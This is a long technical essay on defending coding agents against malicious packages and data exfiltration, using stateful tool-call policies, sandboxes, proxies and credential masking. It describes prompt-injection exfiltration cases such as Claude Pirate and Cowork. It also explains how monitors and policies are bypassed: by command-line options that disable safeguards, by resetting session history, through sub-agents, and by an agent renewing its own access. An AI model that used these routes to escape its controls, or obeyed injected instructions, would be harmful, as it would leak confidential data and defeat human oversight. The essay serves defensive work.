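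The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the maintainer had never published a version from that repository, because npm started checking the permanent identity after the first successful publication. Bloom still found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, and demonstrated the whole attack on a package of its own. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether anybody had used the flaw in a real attack, though Bloom did stop a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages.

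Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it on June 9. GitHub announced a change on October 2, 118 days after the report. A new publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer successfully publishes through it. This leaves a small gap, because a maintainer who sets up the arrangement and renames the repository the next day may be exposed until the deadline passes.

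pnpm's rule against weaker evidence would probably have accepted a hijacked release. The maintainer had never published through the exposed arrangement, so earlier versions often had no proof of origin or a weaker form of it. The attacker's version would have arrived through Trusted Publishing with a valid attestation, which pnpm would count as an improvement. A one-day age limit would at least have delayed it.

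### Install scripts

The first wave of the attack on keyv relied on a `preinstall` script. npm 12, released about four weeks earlier, would have skipped the script under its default settings unless the user had approved it for every version. By default, npm's approval command ties each approval to one version, so a script in a compromised update would need a new approval to run.

Socket, a security company, describes attacks in which packages ran code during installation without declaring a script. The packages included a small file called `binding.gyp`, which npm treated as an instruction to build the package. Scanners that looked only for declared scripts missed them. npm 12 blocks these implicit builds too.

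Skipping install scripts can break packages that need them to build something. npm 12 still finishes the installation when it skips a script. ApostropheCMS, which makes website software, warns that image processing or a database driver may then fail much later, when the program runs. pnpm instead makes the whole installation fail if nobody has reviewed a script, as does npm in its optional strict mode. This is more annoying at the time, but it gives an agent a clear error at the step that caused the problem.

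OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, expects some package authors to move setup work into a separate command that users run themselves. An agent following the package's documentation would run that command as readily as any other, without involving the installer.

### Scanning before import

Scanning a package's code before anyone imports it is the last check before the code runs in the agent's tests. A scanner can find malware that has a valid attestation and no install script, but only in the code it receives. PhantomRaven's packages made npm fetch further packages from outside web addresses during installation, so a scan limited to the archive in the registry would have missed them. npm 12 now blocks such addresses by default. Malware hidden in ordinary runtime code, as in indexed-btree, is harder for a scanner to detect.

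### Defaults, and who can change them

The two main JavaScript installers now have fairly strict defaults. The details for pnpm's scripts come from pnpm's *Build Settings*.

| Default | npm 12 | pnpm |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved install script | Skip it and warn | Fail the installation |
| Minimum age of a version | None | 24 hours |
| Packages from git repositories or outside web addresses | Refuse all | Refuse those that other packages request |

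pnpm introduced its restrictions earlier. Robert checked the dates in the registry and found that it disabled dependencies' scripts in January 2025, eighteen months before npm.

Python's installers leave more to the user. pip checks downloads against checksums only if the user has supplied them. uv, a newer installer, writes checksums into its lock file automatically but, like pip, builds packages from source by default. In 2025, neither imposed a minimum age unless the user set one.

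An agent can undo many of these settings. In npm, a command-line option overrides the project's configuration, which overrides the user's. If a company sets a seven-day minimum release age on every laptop, an agent can cancel it for one command by running `npm install --min-release-age=0`. Another option, `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, bypasses the script approvals, and the agent can normally edit the project file that contains them anyway. Even without an attacker, an agent trying to repair a failed build has an obvious reason to try these options.

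The age limit is therefore safer to enforce on the mirror, which can withhold recently published versions whatever command the agent runs, provided the agent can't switch to another registry. The monitor can refuse the dangerous options and require a person to approve any change to the installer's settings. pnpm takes a similar precaution with its shared build cache. If a project file sets the cache's signing keys, pnpm stops with an error, because anyone could have written a repository that the user has just copied.

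### Rules that depend on the session

The install rule in the earlier Dogwood example blocks every installation after the agent has read the price list. A less restrictive policy would allow new packages before that read and only cached packages afterwards. npm's `--offline` option is suitable after the read because it prevents network requests during installation. The `--prefer-offline` option is unsuitable because it downloads anything missing from the cache.

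The following policy is an untested illustration.

| Proposed action | Before R | After R |
|---|---|---|
| Install a version from the lock file | Allow | Allow from the cache only |
| Install a new package from the approved list | Allow if it is at least seven days old | Refuse |
| Install a new package from outside the list | Ask | Refuse |
| Change the installer's settings | Ask | Refuse |

Allowing only offline installation from a cache after R is more useful than a complete ban, because the agent can still rebuild the project or restore a deleted folder. It also keeps new malicious versions out of the environment that holds the prices. But the cached packages may themselves be malicious, and a malicious package cached in the morning will still install offline in the afternoon. The TanStack attack shows that attackers can get in through a cache, so an agent with confidential data should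 not share a cache with less trusted jobs.

The policy still causes problems if the agent learns from the price list that it needs a currency package. One solution is to use a second agent in a separate environment that never holds the list. The second agent receives a general request, such as "find a package that formats amounts in several currencies", tests candidates with invented prices, and returns a name, a version and a checksum. After a review, a person or a trusted program adds that exact version to the first agent's cache. This process adds delay and requires two environments.

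### Setup and work phases

Some hosted coding agents have different network access during setup than during the task itself. In 2025, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex gave its setup script internet access to install packages and, by default, cut the connection when the agent started work. GitHub's Copilot coding agent ran setup steps first, then restricted the agent's commands with a firewall. The firewall's default list of permitted hosts included the common package registries, so the agent could still install new packages during a task. Either company may have changed these defaults since.

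Codex's arrangement comes close to "new packages only before R", but the switch depends on the phase of the job, not on the data. If the price list is already in the repository, a malicious install script can read it during setup, while the network is open. Codex also made stored secrets available to the setup script and removed them before the agent started, which protected them from the agent but not from a package that ran code during setup.

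The engineer would have to keep the price list out of the repository and supply it only after setup had finished. Until then, the environment could not contain any secrets that give access to the document store. Once the engineer supplies the list, the installer cannot control what the package's code does with the prices.

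## What stops installed code from acting outside the policy?

Once a tool-call monitor has allowed `npm install`, the package's code can open files and network connections without making another tool call that the monitor could check against the policy. The operating system and the network have to restrict code that is already running, because the code must go through them to read a file or send data.

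### Where each monitor's coverage ends

FORGE's guarantee depends on its monitor checking every relevant action, a requirement called complete mediation. FORGE intercepts calls at chosen points in the agent's software, mainly where the framework starts a tool and where common libraries make web requests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code can bypass these points, for instance by writing directly to a network socket. An install script runs as a separate process, so FORGE normally doesn't intercept the calls it makes.

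Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that allow actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing the policy itself. A policy that lets an agent install an unknown package arguably falls under this exclusion if the package runs with the same rights as the monitor, because its code could then edit the policy file.

AgentCore can check only the calls that pass through its gateway. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Brooker explains that a cloud agent can't bypass the gateway because the agent's environment blocks all other network traffic. Ordinary network security, not the policy language, forces calls through the gateway. Brooker leaves agents on laptops for later posts.

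AWS warns that in the cloud version, the caller supplies the session's identifier and a new session starts with an empty history. If a package could use the agent's access to the gateway, it could request a push under a new identifier. A rule against pushing after reading the price list and installing the package would not block this push, because the new session's history contains neither event. A trusted program outside the agent's environment should therefore set the identifier.

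Sapien's design assumes that nothing can bypass its monitor. Tiffany and colleagues also concede that one cannot judge arbitrary code by checking a call's arguments. A payment tool's arguments are the recipient and the amount, but the argument of a tool that runs Python is a whole program. For the Toolathlon tests, they disabled the Python tool and required policies to restrict terminal commands, for example to the search program `grep`. The price-list engineer can't do the same, because the agent has to run the calculator to test it.

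Blocking particular commands is similarly limited, because a permitted command may perform the same operation as a forbidden one. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in the security settings of programming agents. For example, a rule against the download program `curl` does not stop a Python script from making the same request.

Code can also run before a monitor starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, the project's settings contained a command that ran at startup. Anthropic now delays this processing until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

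### Limits on files and processes

A sandbox applies to a command and every process it starts, so it covers even an install script that the agent has no information about. Claude Code and Codex both have one. The table gives their documented defaults, as of October 2026 for Claude Code and June 2026 for Codex. The last three rows for Claude Code apply once the user turns the sandbox on.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
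|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | Most files |
| Network access | No permitted domains at first; asks about new ones | Off; asks before running a command that needs it |

Under either set of defaults, a malicious package could read the price list from almost any folder on the laptop. It would then need a permitted way to send the prices out. The engineer can deny commands access to particular files, but that doesn't help if the agent has saved a working copy of the list among the project's files.

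Claude Code's sandbox has three gaps. According to Anthropic, it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools, so blocking `cat` from opening the price list doesn't block the Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and an allow-rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. An engineer who has allowed all `npm` commands could therefore give an install script full access to the machine. The settings `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` close the last two gaps.

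The sandbox also protects some files inside the folders where commands may write, including Claude Code's settings, the editor's settings and the scripts that git runs automatically. This makes it harder for a package to use one session to plant a command that steals the prices in the next.

Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 programming agents and confirmed 205 implementations, about half of which were off unless the user enabled them.

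### The proxy and name lookups

On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested host against the list of permitted domains before looking up its address, so a package can't leak prices through lookups of an attacker's domain. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a 2025 flaw in Claude Code that let data out through name lookups.

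Codex needs two settings for a similar restriction. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning on network access alone gives commands unrestricted connections. The user must also turn on the proxy, which blocks every outside destination until someone allows it. Codex also refuses domain names that resolve to private addresses, to protect machines on the company's internal network. OpenAI describes this check as best-effort, because a hostile domain can change its address between the check and the connection. It recommends further controls at a lower level of the network.

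For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Installed code's network access also depends on how long an approval lasts. If the engineer answers "Yes" to Claude Code's prompt about the npm registry, the registry stays reachable for the rest of the session, even after the agent has read the prices. In auto mode, recent versions approve a host for only one command, so the installation can reach the registry but a later test that runs the package cannot.

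Zhu and colleagues tested network isolation by running 23 programming tasks with planted attacks in six agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. Isolation reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. A network block that begins only when the agent opens a confidential file would probably reduce task completion less, because the agent could download what it needed beforehand. This is a guess, since the two kinds of block can interfere with different parts of a task.

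### Files that left through a permitted host

In October 2025, Rehberger showed that an attacker could get files out of one of Claude's environments using only permitted hosts. The environment let Claude run code and, by default, contact package registries and a few other services, including Anthropic's own API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude gather the user's data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 MB at a time.

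Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, treating it as a matter of model safety. On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

Prompt Armor's attack on Claude Cowork used the same weakness. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) covered it on January 14, 81 days after Rehberger's report. Anthropic has since fixed Cowork with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger's October blog post had recommended essentially the same fix, which was to restrict Claude to the logged-in user's account.

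Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain grants access to every function available there. A public package registry, for example, accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an installed package could publish the price list there if its author supplied an account. Permitting all of GitHub for the final push is risky for the same reason. A company mirror that only serves downloads is safer to permit than a public registry.

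A proxy that checks only host names cannot tell a push to the team's repository from a push to a stranger's repository on the same host. It would have to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again, which Claude Code's proxy doesn't do by default. Anthropic warns that code may even reach a forbidden host by giving the proxy a permitted host name and putting the real destination inside the encrypted request.

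### Credentials that the agent never holds

A package cannot steal an access token that is not in its environment. Zaharia and colleagues write that Omnigent's proxy can keep the engineer's GitHub token and add it only to approved requests.

Claude Code has a similar feature called masking. A sandboxed command gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the token, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token when the command sends a request to a permitted host. The user has to name each credential to mask and should also name the hosts that may receive it. If the user names no hosts, the proxy will send the real token to any permitted host that the command sends the placeholder to.

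Masking the token stops a malicious package from stealing it, but not from misusing it. If the package sends its own push request with the placeholder, the proxy will add the real token as it would for the agent. For the price list, the proxy should therefore add the token only to the one push the engineer has approved.

Keeping credentials out of reach also helps when the model itself sends the data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a defence that looked for untrusted text had nothing to detect. Blocking access to the credential file or the outside address would have prevented the theft in every run.

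### A separate machine

Ordinary sandboxes and containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer. A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake can let code escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that deliberately includes known weaknesses of this kind. Capable models could find and exploit them.

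Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The code can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. Companies' usual security software can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic provides logs afterwards, but these don't allow live monitoring.

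Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside because a startup failure made the product unusable. The code the agent writes still runs inside. With this arrangement, the model could read the price list through a tool outside the virtual machine, while the currency package ran inside the machine, which would not contain the list. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

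### Connecting the layers to the session's history

Omnigent already offers stateful policies, a sandbox and a proxy in one product. The following untested design connects such parts, so that a change in the policy's state also changes what running code can reach. For the price calculator, it would work like this:

1. The harness starts a virtual machine that contains the project but no price list and no credentials. The proxy permits only downloads from the company's package mirror.
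2. The agent installs the currency package there. The monitor sets a flag for I. The package's code may run, but it has no prices to read.
3. The agent asks to open the price list. The monitor sets a flag for R and holds the call.
4. The proxy removes the mirror from its list and closes all existing connections.
5. The harness stops every process in the virtual machine and replaces the machine with a fresh one, which contains the project's source files and the package version already installed.
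6. The monitor releases the price list to the model. The file itself stays outside the virtual machine.
7. The agent writes the calculator and tests it with invented prices.
8. The agent proposes the push. The monitor shows the engineer the changes and the people who can read the repository, with a warning that the agent has read the price list.
9. If the engineer approves, a trusted program outside the virtual machine pushes exactly the commits the engineer reviewed. The proxy adds the access token to that request alone.

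The monitor must not release the list until steps 4 and 5 have succeeded. In a simpler design that put the list on the same machine as the package, a program left running in the background could send the prices out during even a short delay. The network has to stay closed until the job ends, because stopping the package's processes only works until the next test starts the package again.

The fresh machine removes background programs and any settings the package altered outside the project, but not changes to the project's own source files, which the harness copies across. The engineer will find those changes only by reviewing every changed file, including files the agent never edited. The harness could help by marking changes that did not come from the agent's edits.

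This review matters most if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent types real prices into a test file. The package can read them when the test runs. It can't contact anyone, but it can copy the prices in disguised form into another source file, and the approved push would then send them to the contractors. A check for exact prices would probably miss the disguised copy, but an engineer might notice an unexplained block of text in a file unrelated to the task.

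The push in step 9 runs outside the virtual machine because the package must not have access to the token. But git can automatically run scripts stored with a repository, so a malicious package could have added one that would run outside the virtual machine during the push. To prevent this, the trusted program should push from a clean copy without those scripts.

If the agent follows hidden instructions in the package's documentation and runs a command to send the prices to an outside address, the closed network blocks the transfer. The harness must apply the same restriction to web and email tools, which run outside the virtual machine. Instructions to include "complete sample data" in the repository are harder to stop, because the design relies on the engineer to notice the prices in step 8.

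The agent can't consult online documentation after R, and any further package has to come from a separate environment.

### Tests with hostile packages

No published benchmark appears to measure whether a policy keeps confidential documents from leaving when the agent is also given a hostile package. The results reported for FORGE, Sapien and similar policies do not cover this case. Tiffany and colleagues note that AgentDojo, which most of these studies used, has no general tool for running code, so agents in it have no ordinary way to install a package. FORGE's demonstration with Copilot concerned a flaw in the agent's own code, not a hostile package.

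*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested whether nine combinations of harness and model installed bad packages when a project's setup instructions led to them. The agents usually caught obvious misspellings but missed most untrusted sources. The harness mattered as much as the model. In one comparison, the same model caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all 10 runs through one harness, but in only 9 of 30 through another. When the untrusted registry was on the internet, the model caught it in none of 10 runs through the first harness and all 10 through the second. An automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap in detection. The study did not measure what data left after installation.

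*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) built ten malicious packages and hosted them on a local copy of PyPI, where agents could install them without endangering anyone else. *Trojan Horse* (2026) provides poisoned copies of real projects, along with ordinary tasks such as fixing a bug or configuring dependencies. A combined test could reuse methods from both.

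The price calculator could serve as such a test. The researchers would fill the price list with distinctive invented prices and prepare two versions of the currency package, one harmless and one that tried to steal the list. They would run each version with no protection, with a tool-call policy alone, with a sandbox and proxy alone, and with the joined design, for eight conditions in total. They would then search the network traffic, the pushed commits and a later session for the prices. The runs with the harmless package would show how often each protection prevented the agent from finishing the calculator.

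## How do such policies fail in daily use?

A correctly worded stateful rule can still let confidential data out if the monitor's history is incomplete. This may happen because a session ended, an agent made several calls at once, or work passed to another agent with its own history. The rule can also be wrong, and an approval can stay valid after the person who gave it has changed their mind.

### New sessions with an empty history

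A caller can reset AgentCore's history by choosing a new session identifier, so AWS warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller. An engineer can also reset the history without meaning to, for example by opening a new chat.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* compares four ways of assigning identifiers. The table applies them to the push rule, which blocks pushing the code (P) after both reading the price list (R) and installing the package (I).

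| A new identifier for each | Effect on the push rule |
|---|---|
| Request | The rule never applies, because there is no history |
| Task | It covers the calculator job, but not a later task that reuses the same files |
| Conversation | It covers the job until the engineer opens a new chat |
| User | It covers everything the engineer's agent did in the last 24 hours, related or not |

AWS recommends one identifier per conversation for most uses. One identifier per user protects the price list better, but an engineer whose agent read the list and installed a package in the morning would then need approval for an unrelated push in the afternoon. AgentCore also handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so AWS advises keeping sessions narrow.

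Some rules work only if a session is defined broadly. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a daily cap across a customer's concurrent sessions as an example of a rule that AgentCore cannot enforce. Giving each user a single session identifier gets around this by combining those sessions into one.

Developers can't leave the choice to the protocol that connects agents to tools. The main one, the Model Context Protocol, removed its own sessions in its July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS*.

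If the agent runs on AWS's hosting service, the application sets the identifier once, at the start. A signed token carries it from step to step, so nobody can alter it along the way. The gateway combines the identifier with the user's login, so two users who choose the same identifier still have separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, those users share a history, and a colleague's approval could count as the engineer's.

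An ordinary rule change can also erase the history. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions because their records may not fit the new rules. The next call fails, and the application has to start a new session. Suppose the agent reads the price list at 11:00 and installs the package at 11:30, and an administrator corrects an unrelated rule at noon. If the harness continues the same conversation in a new session, the prices are still in the model's input, but the gateway has no record of R or I and allows the push. The harness should therefore also clear the model's context and the working folder, or send every push to a person until the job is finished.

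### Files and memory that outlast the session

A new session clears the monitor's history but not the disk or the agent's long-term memory. On Monday the agent might read the price list and save a note that a licence costs €249. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads the note, installs a package and pushes code with the price in it. The push rule doesn't apply because the agent didn't open the list on Tuesday.

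Untrusted text can return in the same way. If the agent saves an injected instruction to its memory, it later reads it as one of its own notes, with no sign that it came from an untrusted source.

The remedy is to keep the record for as long as the data it describes. A file or note made from the price list can carry the list's label, so that opening it sets the flag for R. If the storage can't hold labels, a new session could start with all the previous session's flags, unless the harness has given it an empty folder and an empty memory. The flags would then never clear by themselves on a long project, so the engineer would occasionally have to start again from a clean copy.

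### Parallel calls

Agents often make several tool calls at once. InfoQ reports an example from AWS with a $5,000 cap, in which three $2,000 transfers arrive before any of them has finished.

| Transfer | Total of finished transfers | Total of requested transfers, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

A rule that adds up only completed transfers allows all three transfers, and $6,000 leaves the account, whereas one that adds up requests refuses the third. AgentCore decides one request at a time, but that doesn't prevent this, because it can authorise the second transfer while the bank is still processing the first.

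Counting requests can also overstate how much the agent has transferred. A transfer that fails at the bank still uses up part of the allowance, and if a reply gets lost and the harness repeats the call, the same transfer counts twice. Giving each transfer its own number would let the tool detect a repeat and avoid paying twice, but the gateway's total would still include both requests.

Single-use approvals have a similar gap. AWS's example permits a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the latest approval, so two parallel transfers could both use the same approval. The exception suggested earlier for approved pushes would fail in the same way. If the rule checked for requested transfers instead of finished ones, each request would block itself, because the history includes the call under review.

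A better approval specifies what it covers. In one of AWS's examples, a supervisor approves a refund for a particular charge, and the approval can't be used for any other charge. A payment request could include its approval number, and a second rule could refuse any later request with the same number. For a push, the approval can specify the repository and the commit hash. There is no need to count uses, because pushing the same commit twice publishes nothing new.

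A rule that requires one call before another should usually count the first call only after it has finished. For example, a rule that requires an identity check before a payment is useless if a failed check satisfies it. AgentCore records a result shortly after the call completes, so an agent that proposes the payment too quickly may be refused even though the check succeeded. AWS advises waiting for the first result before making the second call.

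### Work passed to sub-agents

Suppose the main agent reads the price list, installs the package and writes the calculator, then asks a sub-agent to publish it. If the sub-agent has its own session, that session contains only P, so the push rule allows the push.

Both agents need to share one history. Passing on the session identifier may not be enough in AgentCore, because the gateway treats the same identifier under a different login as a different session. AWS's signed token solves this by carrying both the session identifier and the original caller's identity. It works automatically between AWS's own components within one account and region. The company must program any other server on the route to forward the token.

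A sub-agent in a supplier's AWS account is therefore outside the shared history. The monitor should treat the handover to it as an outbound message and check the contents before they leave. Where one company runs all the agents, FORGE's event graph is more precise because it records which messages reached which agent. Ready-made support is still limited, and Dogwood's developers list rules for handovers between agents as future work.

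### Missing and wrong labels

The push rule depends on the agent calling `read_prices`. If a colleague has exported the list to a file called `old_rates.csv` in the project folder, the agent can open that copy with its ordinary file tool, and the history will then contain no R. A policy based on document labels fails in the same way when nobody has labelled the document.

One remedy is to treat every unlabelled document as confidential until somebody decides otherwise. Sinha and Zaharia's risk score avoids labels by adding 30 points for each document, whatever it contains. But an agent that opens a style guide and a holiday calendar reaches 60 points and loses its email tool, just as it would after opening two confidential contracts.

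Labelling folders is a reasonable compromise. If everything in the finance folder is confidential, a new file there gets the right label automatically, although a copy saved elsewhere does not. Searching outgoing commits for a few distinctive prices would catch prices copied unchanged, whatever the file's label, but not prices added into a total.

### Permission that outlasts consent

Suppose a rule allows a push if an engineer has given any approval in the last ten minutes. An engineer approves a push at 9:00, notices a mistake at 9:03 and tells the agent in the chat to wait. A push at 9:05 still goes through, because the monitor's history includes the approval but not the later message.

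AWS's documentation describes a pattern that would help, which permits an action if a confirmation took place recently and no cancelling event has finished since. For the push, the harness could provide a "stop" button that records such an event. A change of mind in ordinary chat is harder to detect, and a model that looked for one would sometimes miss it.

Finishing a job doesn't cancel its permissions. AgentCore has no command for closing a session, so the session stays open until it has been inactive for 24 hours. The application should discard the session identifier when the job ends and give approvals short time limits.

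### Rules kept in the prompt

People also state rules in the conversation, for example "Nothing goes to the contractors before Friday." If the harness later summarizes the conversation and leaves that sentence out, the model no longer has the rule in its input, and no error message appears. A whole policy written into the prompt can disappear in the same way.

The rule has to be in the monitor, because the monitor does not depend on the length of the conversation. In Omnigent, the agent could propose a policy that blocks such pushes until Friday, and the policy would take effect once the user approved it. The sentence is still worth keeping in the prompt, because an agent that has the rule can take it into account when planning and avoid a refusal.

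### Confidential data in the event log

After R, the monitor's history may contain the whole price list as tool output. After 24 hours, AgentCore deletes the events it uses for temporal rules, which limits the exposure. But a company that wants to test new rules on old sessions has to keep its own copies for longer.

Those copies can contain much less. The push rule needs only the session, the time and the name of each action. A rule that compares account numbers can compare keyed hashes instead, which are scrambled values computed with a secret key. Ordinary hashes would not protect prices, because there are only a million possible prices from €0.01 to €10,000, and anyone with the log could hash them all and look for matches. However, a future rule may need a detail that the copies left out.

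Logs also contain text that attackers wrote. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service, released in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft rules from company documents and, if the team chooses, from tool-call logs. An instruction planted on a web page could reach the drafting model through such a log. A team must approve Greenlight's rules, so the reviewers should compare each draft with the written requirement and not rely on the model's explanation of the draft.

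### A rule that means the opposite

The reversed trading rule in AWS's private-banking post, as printed in a copy hosted by HKU SPACE in Hong Kong, shows how easily such a mistake can happen. It was meant to require contact with the advisor in the last 15 minutes. Shortened, it reads:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 15m
        Action::"interact_advisor"::response{ eventResource: resource }
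};
```

In English, "the agent loses access unless the advisor has been in touch" is correct. But here `unless` belongs to a `permit`, so the rule grants access unless the advisor has been in touch. If no other rule permits the trade, the results are:

| Last contact with the advisor | Intended decision | Decision under the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes ago | Allow | Deny |
| 20 minutes ago | Deny | Allow |
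| Never | Deny | Allow |

Replacing `unless` with `when` corrects this rule on its own, and AWS's current documentation uses that form for similar conditions. It would not be enough in the banking example, because another rule permits any trade below $25,000, even while the advisor is away. A prohibition works whatever the other rules permit:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
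unless temporal {
    formerly within 15m
        Action::"interact_advisor"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The rule also depends on an `interact_advisor` event, but `interact_advisor` is not among the five tools that the post gives the agent, and a message typed into a chat window is not a tool call. The application would have to reliably record each contact as an event at the gateway. Without such events, the printed rule would allow every trade, while the `forbid` version would refuse every trade, which is much easier to notice. If the agent could call `interact_advisor` itself, it might renew its own access with nobody present.

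Automatic validation would not catch the reversal. According to AWS, its validator checks whether a rule is well formed and uses names that exist, but a person has to judge whether the rule means what was intended. A small table of cases like the one above takes a few minutes to write and would have exposed the mistake.

### Can the agent switch the policy off?

Sinha and Zaharia asked their vendor-review agent to turn off its risk-score policy, but it couldn't. Omnigent gives agents no tool for removing a policy, requires a person to approve each new one, and blocks an action if any policy denies it.

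Human approval of an added policy is useful even though the policy can't lift a block, because an unwanted policy could stop legitimate work. Omnigent policies can also change messages, so a badly chosen one could corrupt what the agent sends.

Adding rules is more dangerous in AgentCore. A new `permit` can allow an action that no earlier rule allowed. Adding any temporal rule, even a stricter one, also ends open sessions and erases their history. An agent that can run commands with an administrator's AWS credentials could therefore clear the record of R and I without changing the push rule. Neither the agent nor an installed package should be able to read those credentials.

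### Testing a policy before it blocks anything

A team can test a new rule in four steps, after writing down a few cases and the right decision for each.

1. Run the rule in log-only mode, which AgentCore allows for a single policy while the others stay in force. AWS advises against switching existing production policies to log-only, because they would stop protecting the system.
2. Replay recorded sessions through the rule. Greenlight does part of this by showing which recorded calls a proposed change would block. It also flags rules that conflict with each other.
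3. Plant attacks, using invented prices. Some should target the history itself, for example by starting a new session between R and P, pushing through a sub-agent, or opening an unlabelled copy of the list.
4. Count the legitimate sessions that the rule would have interrupted, and have someone check a sample of them.

Log-only mode can overstate how often a policy would block an agent. Suppose an agent reads confidential data, installs a package and then pushes, under both the push rule and the install rule, which forbids installation after a confidential read. In log-only mode, the installation goes ahead, so the log shows two blocks, one for the installation and one for the push. With the rules in force, only the installation is blocked, because a refused installation doesn't count towards the push rule. The team should therefore count interrupted sessions rather than blocked calls, and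 run some tests with real blocking to find out what the agent does after a refusal. Replaying recorded sessions has the same limitation, because the recorded actions can't change in response to a block.

The planted attacks are essential because a rule that never blocks anything produces no false blocks. If the banking team's recordings contained no `interact_advisor` events, the reversed rule would have allowed every recorded trade and appeared correct. A planted trade after 20 minutes without contact would have revealed the error.

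### How many of the stops are needless?

Real attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate policy mostly stops innocent work. Suppose there are two attacks in 1,000 sessions, and the policy stops both but also interrupts 5% of the legitimate sessions:

998 × 0.05 ≈ 50 needless stops.

Only 2 of the 52 stops, or one in 26, block something dangerous. If each stop is a request for approval, the engineer will see about 25 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. For half of the stops to block something dangerous, the false-block rate would have to fall to 2 / 998, or about 0.2%.

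A policy's error rate per session can be much higher than its error rate per call. If the policy wrongly blocks one in 1,000 legitimate calls and a session contains 40 checked calls, the chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%, assuming the errors are independent.

Confirming a low error rate also takes many sessions. If a test of n legitimate sessions produces no false blocks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 clean sessions, and showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500. The same formula applies to attacks. A policy that stops all of 30 planted attacks might still miss up to 10% of attacks of that kind, and more if the 30 were small variations on one idea.

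A narrower rule may reduce needless stops without missing more attacks. Suppose all 50 needless stops are pushes after R and I, and 40 of those pushes go to repositories that only staff who may see the prices can read. If the monitor checks who can read each repository and exempts pushes to those repositories, 10 needless stops remain. If both attacks target repositories that contractors can read, the policy still stops them, and 2 of the 12 remaining stops are attacks.
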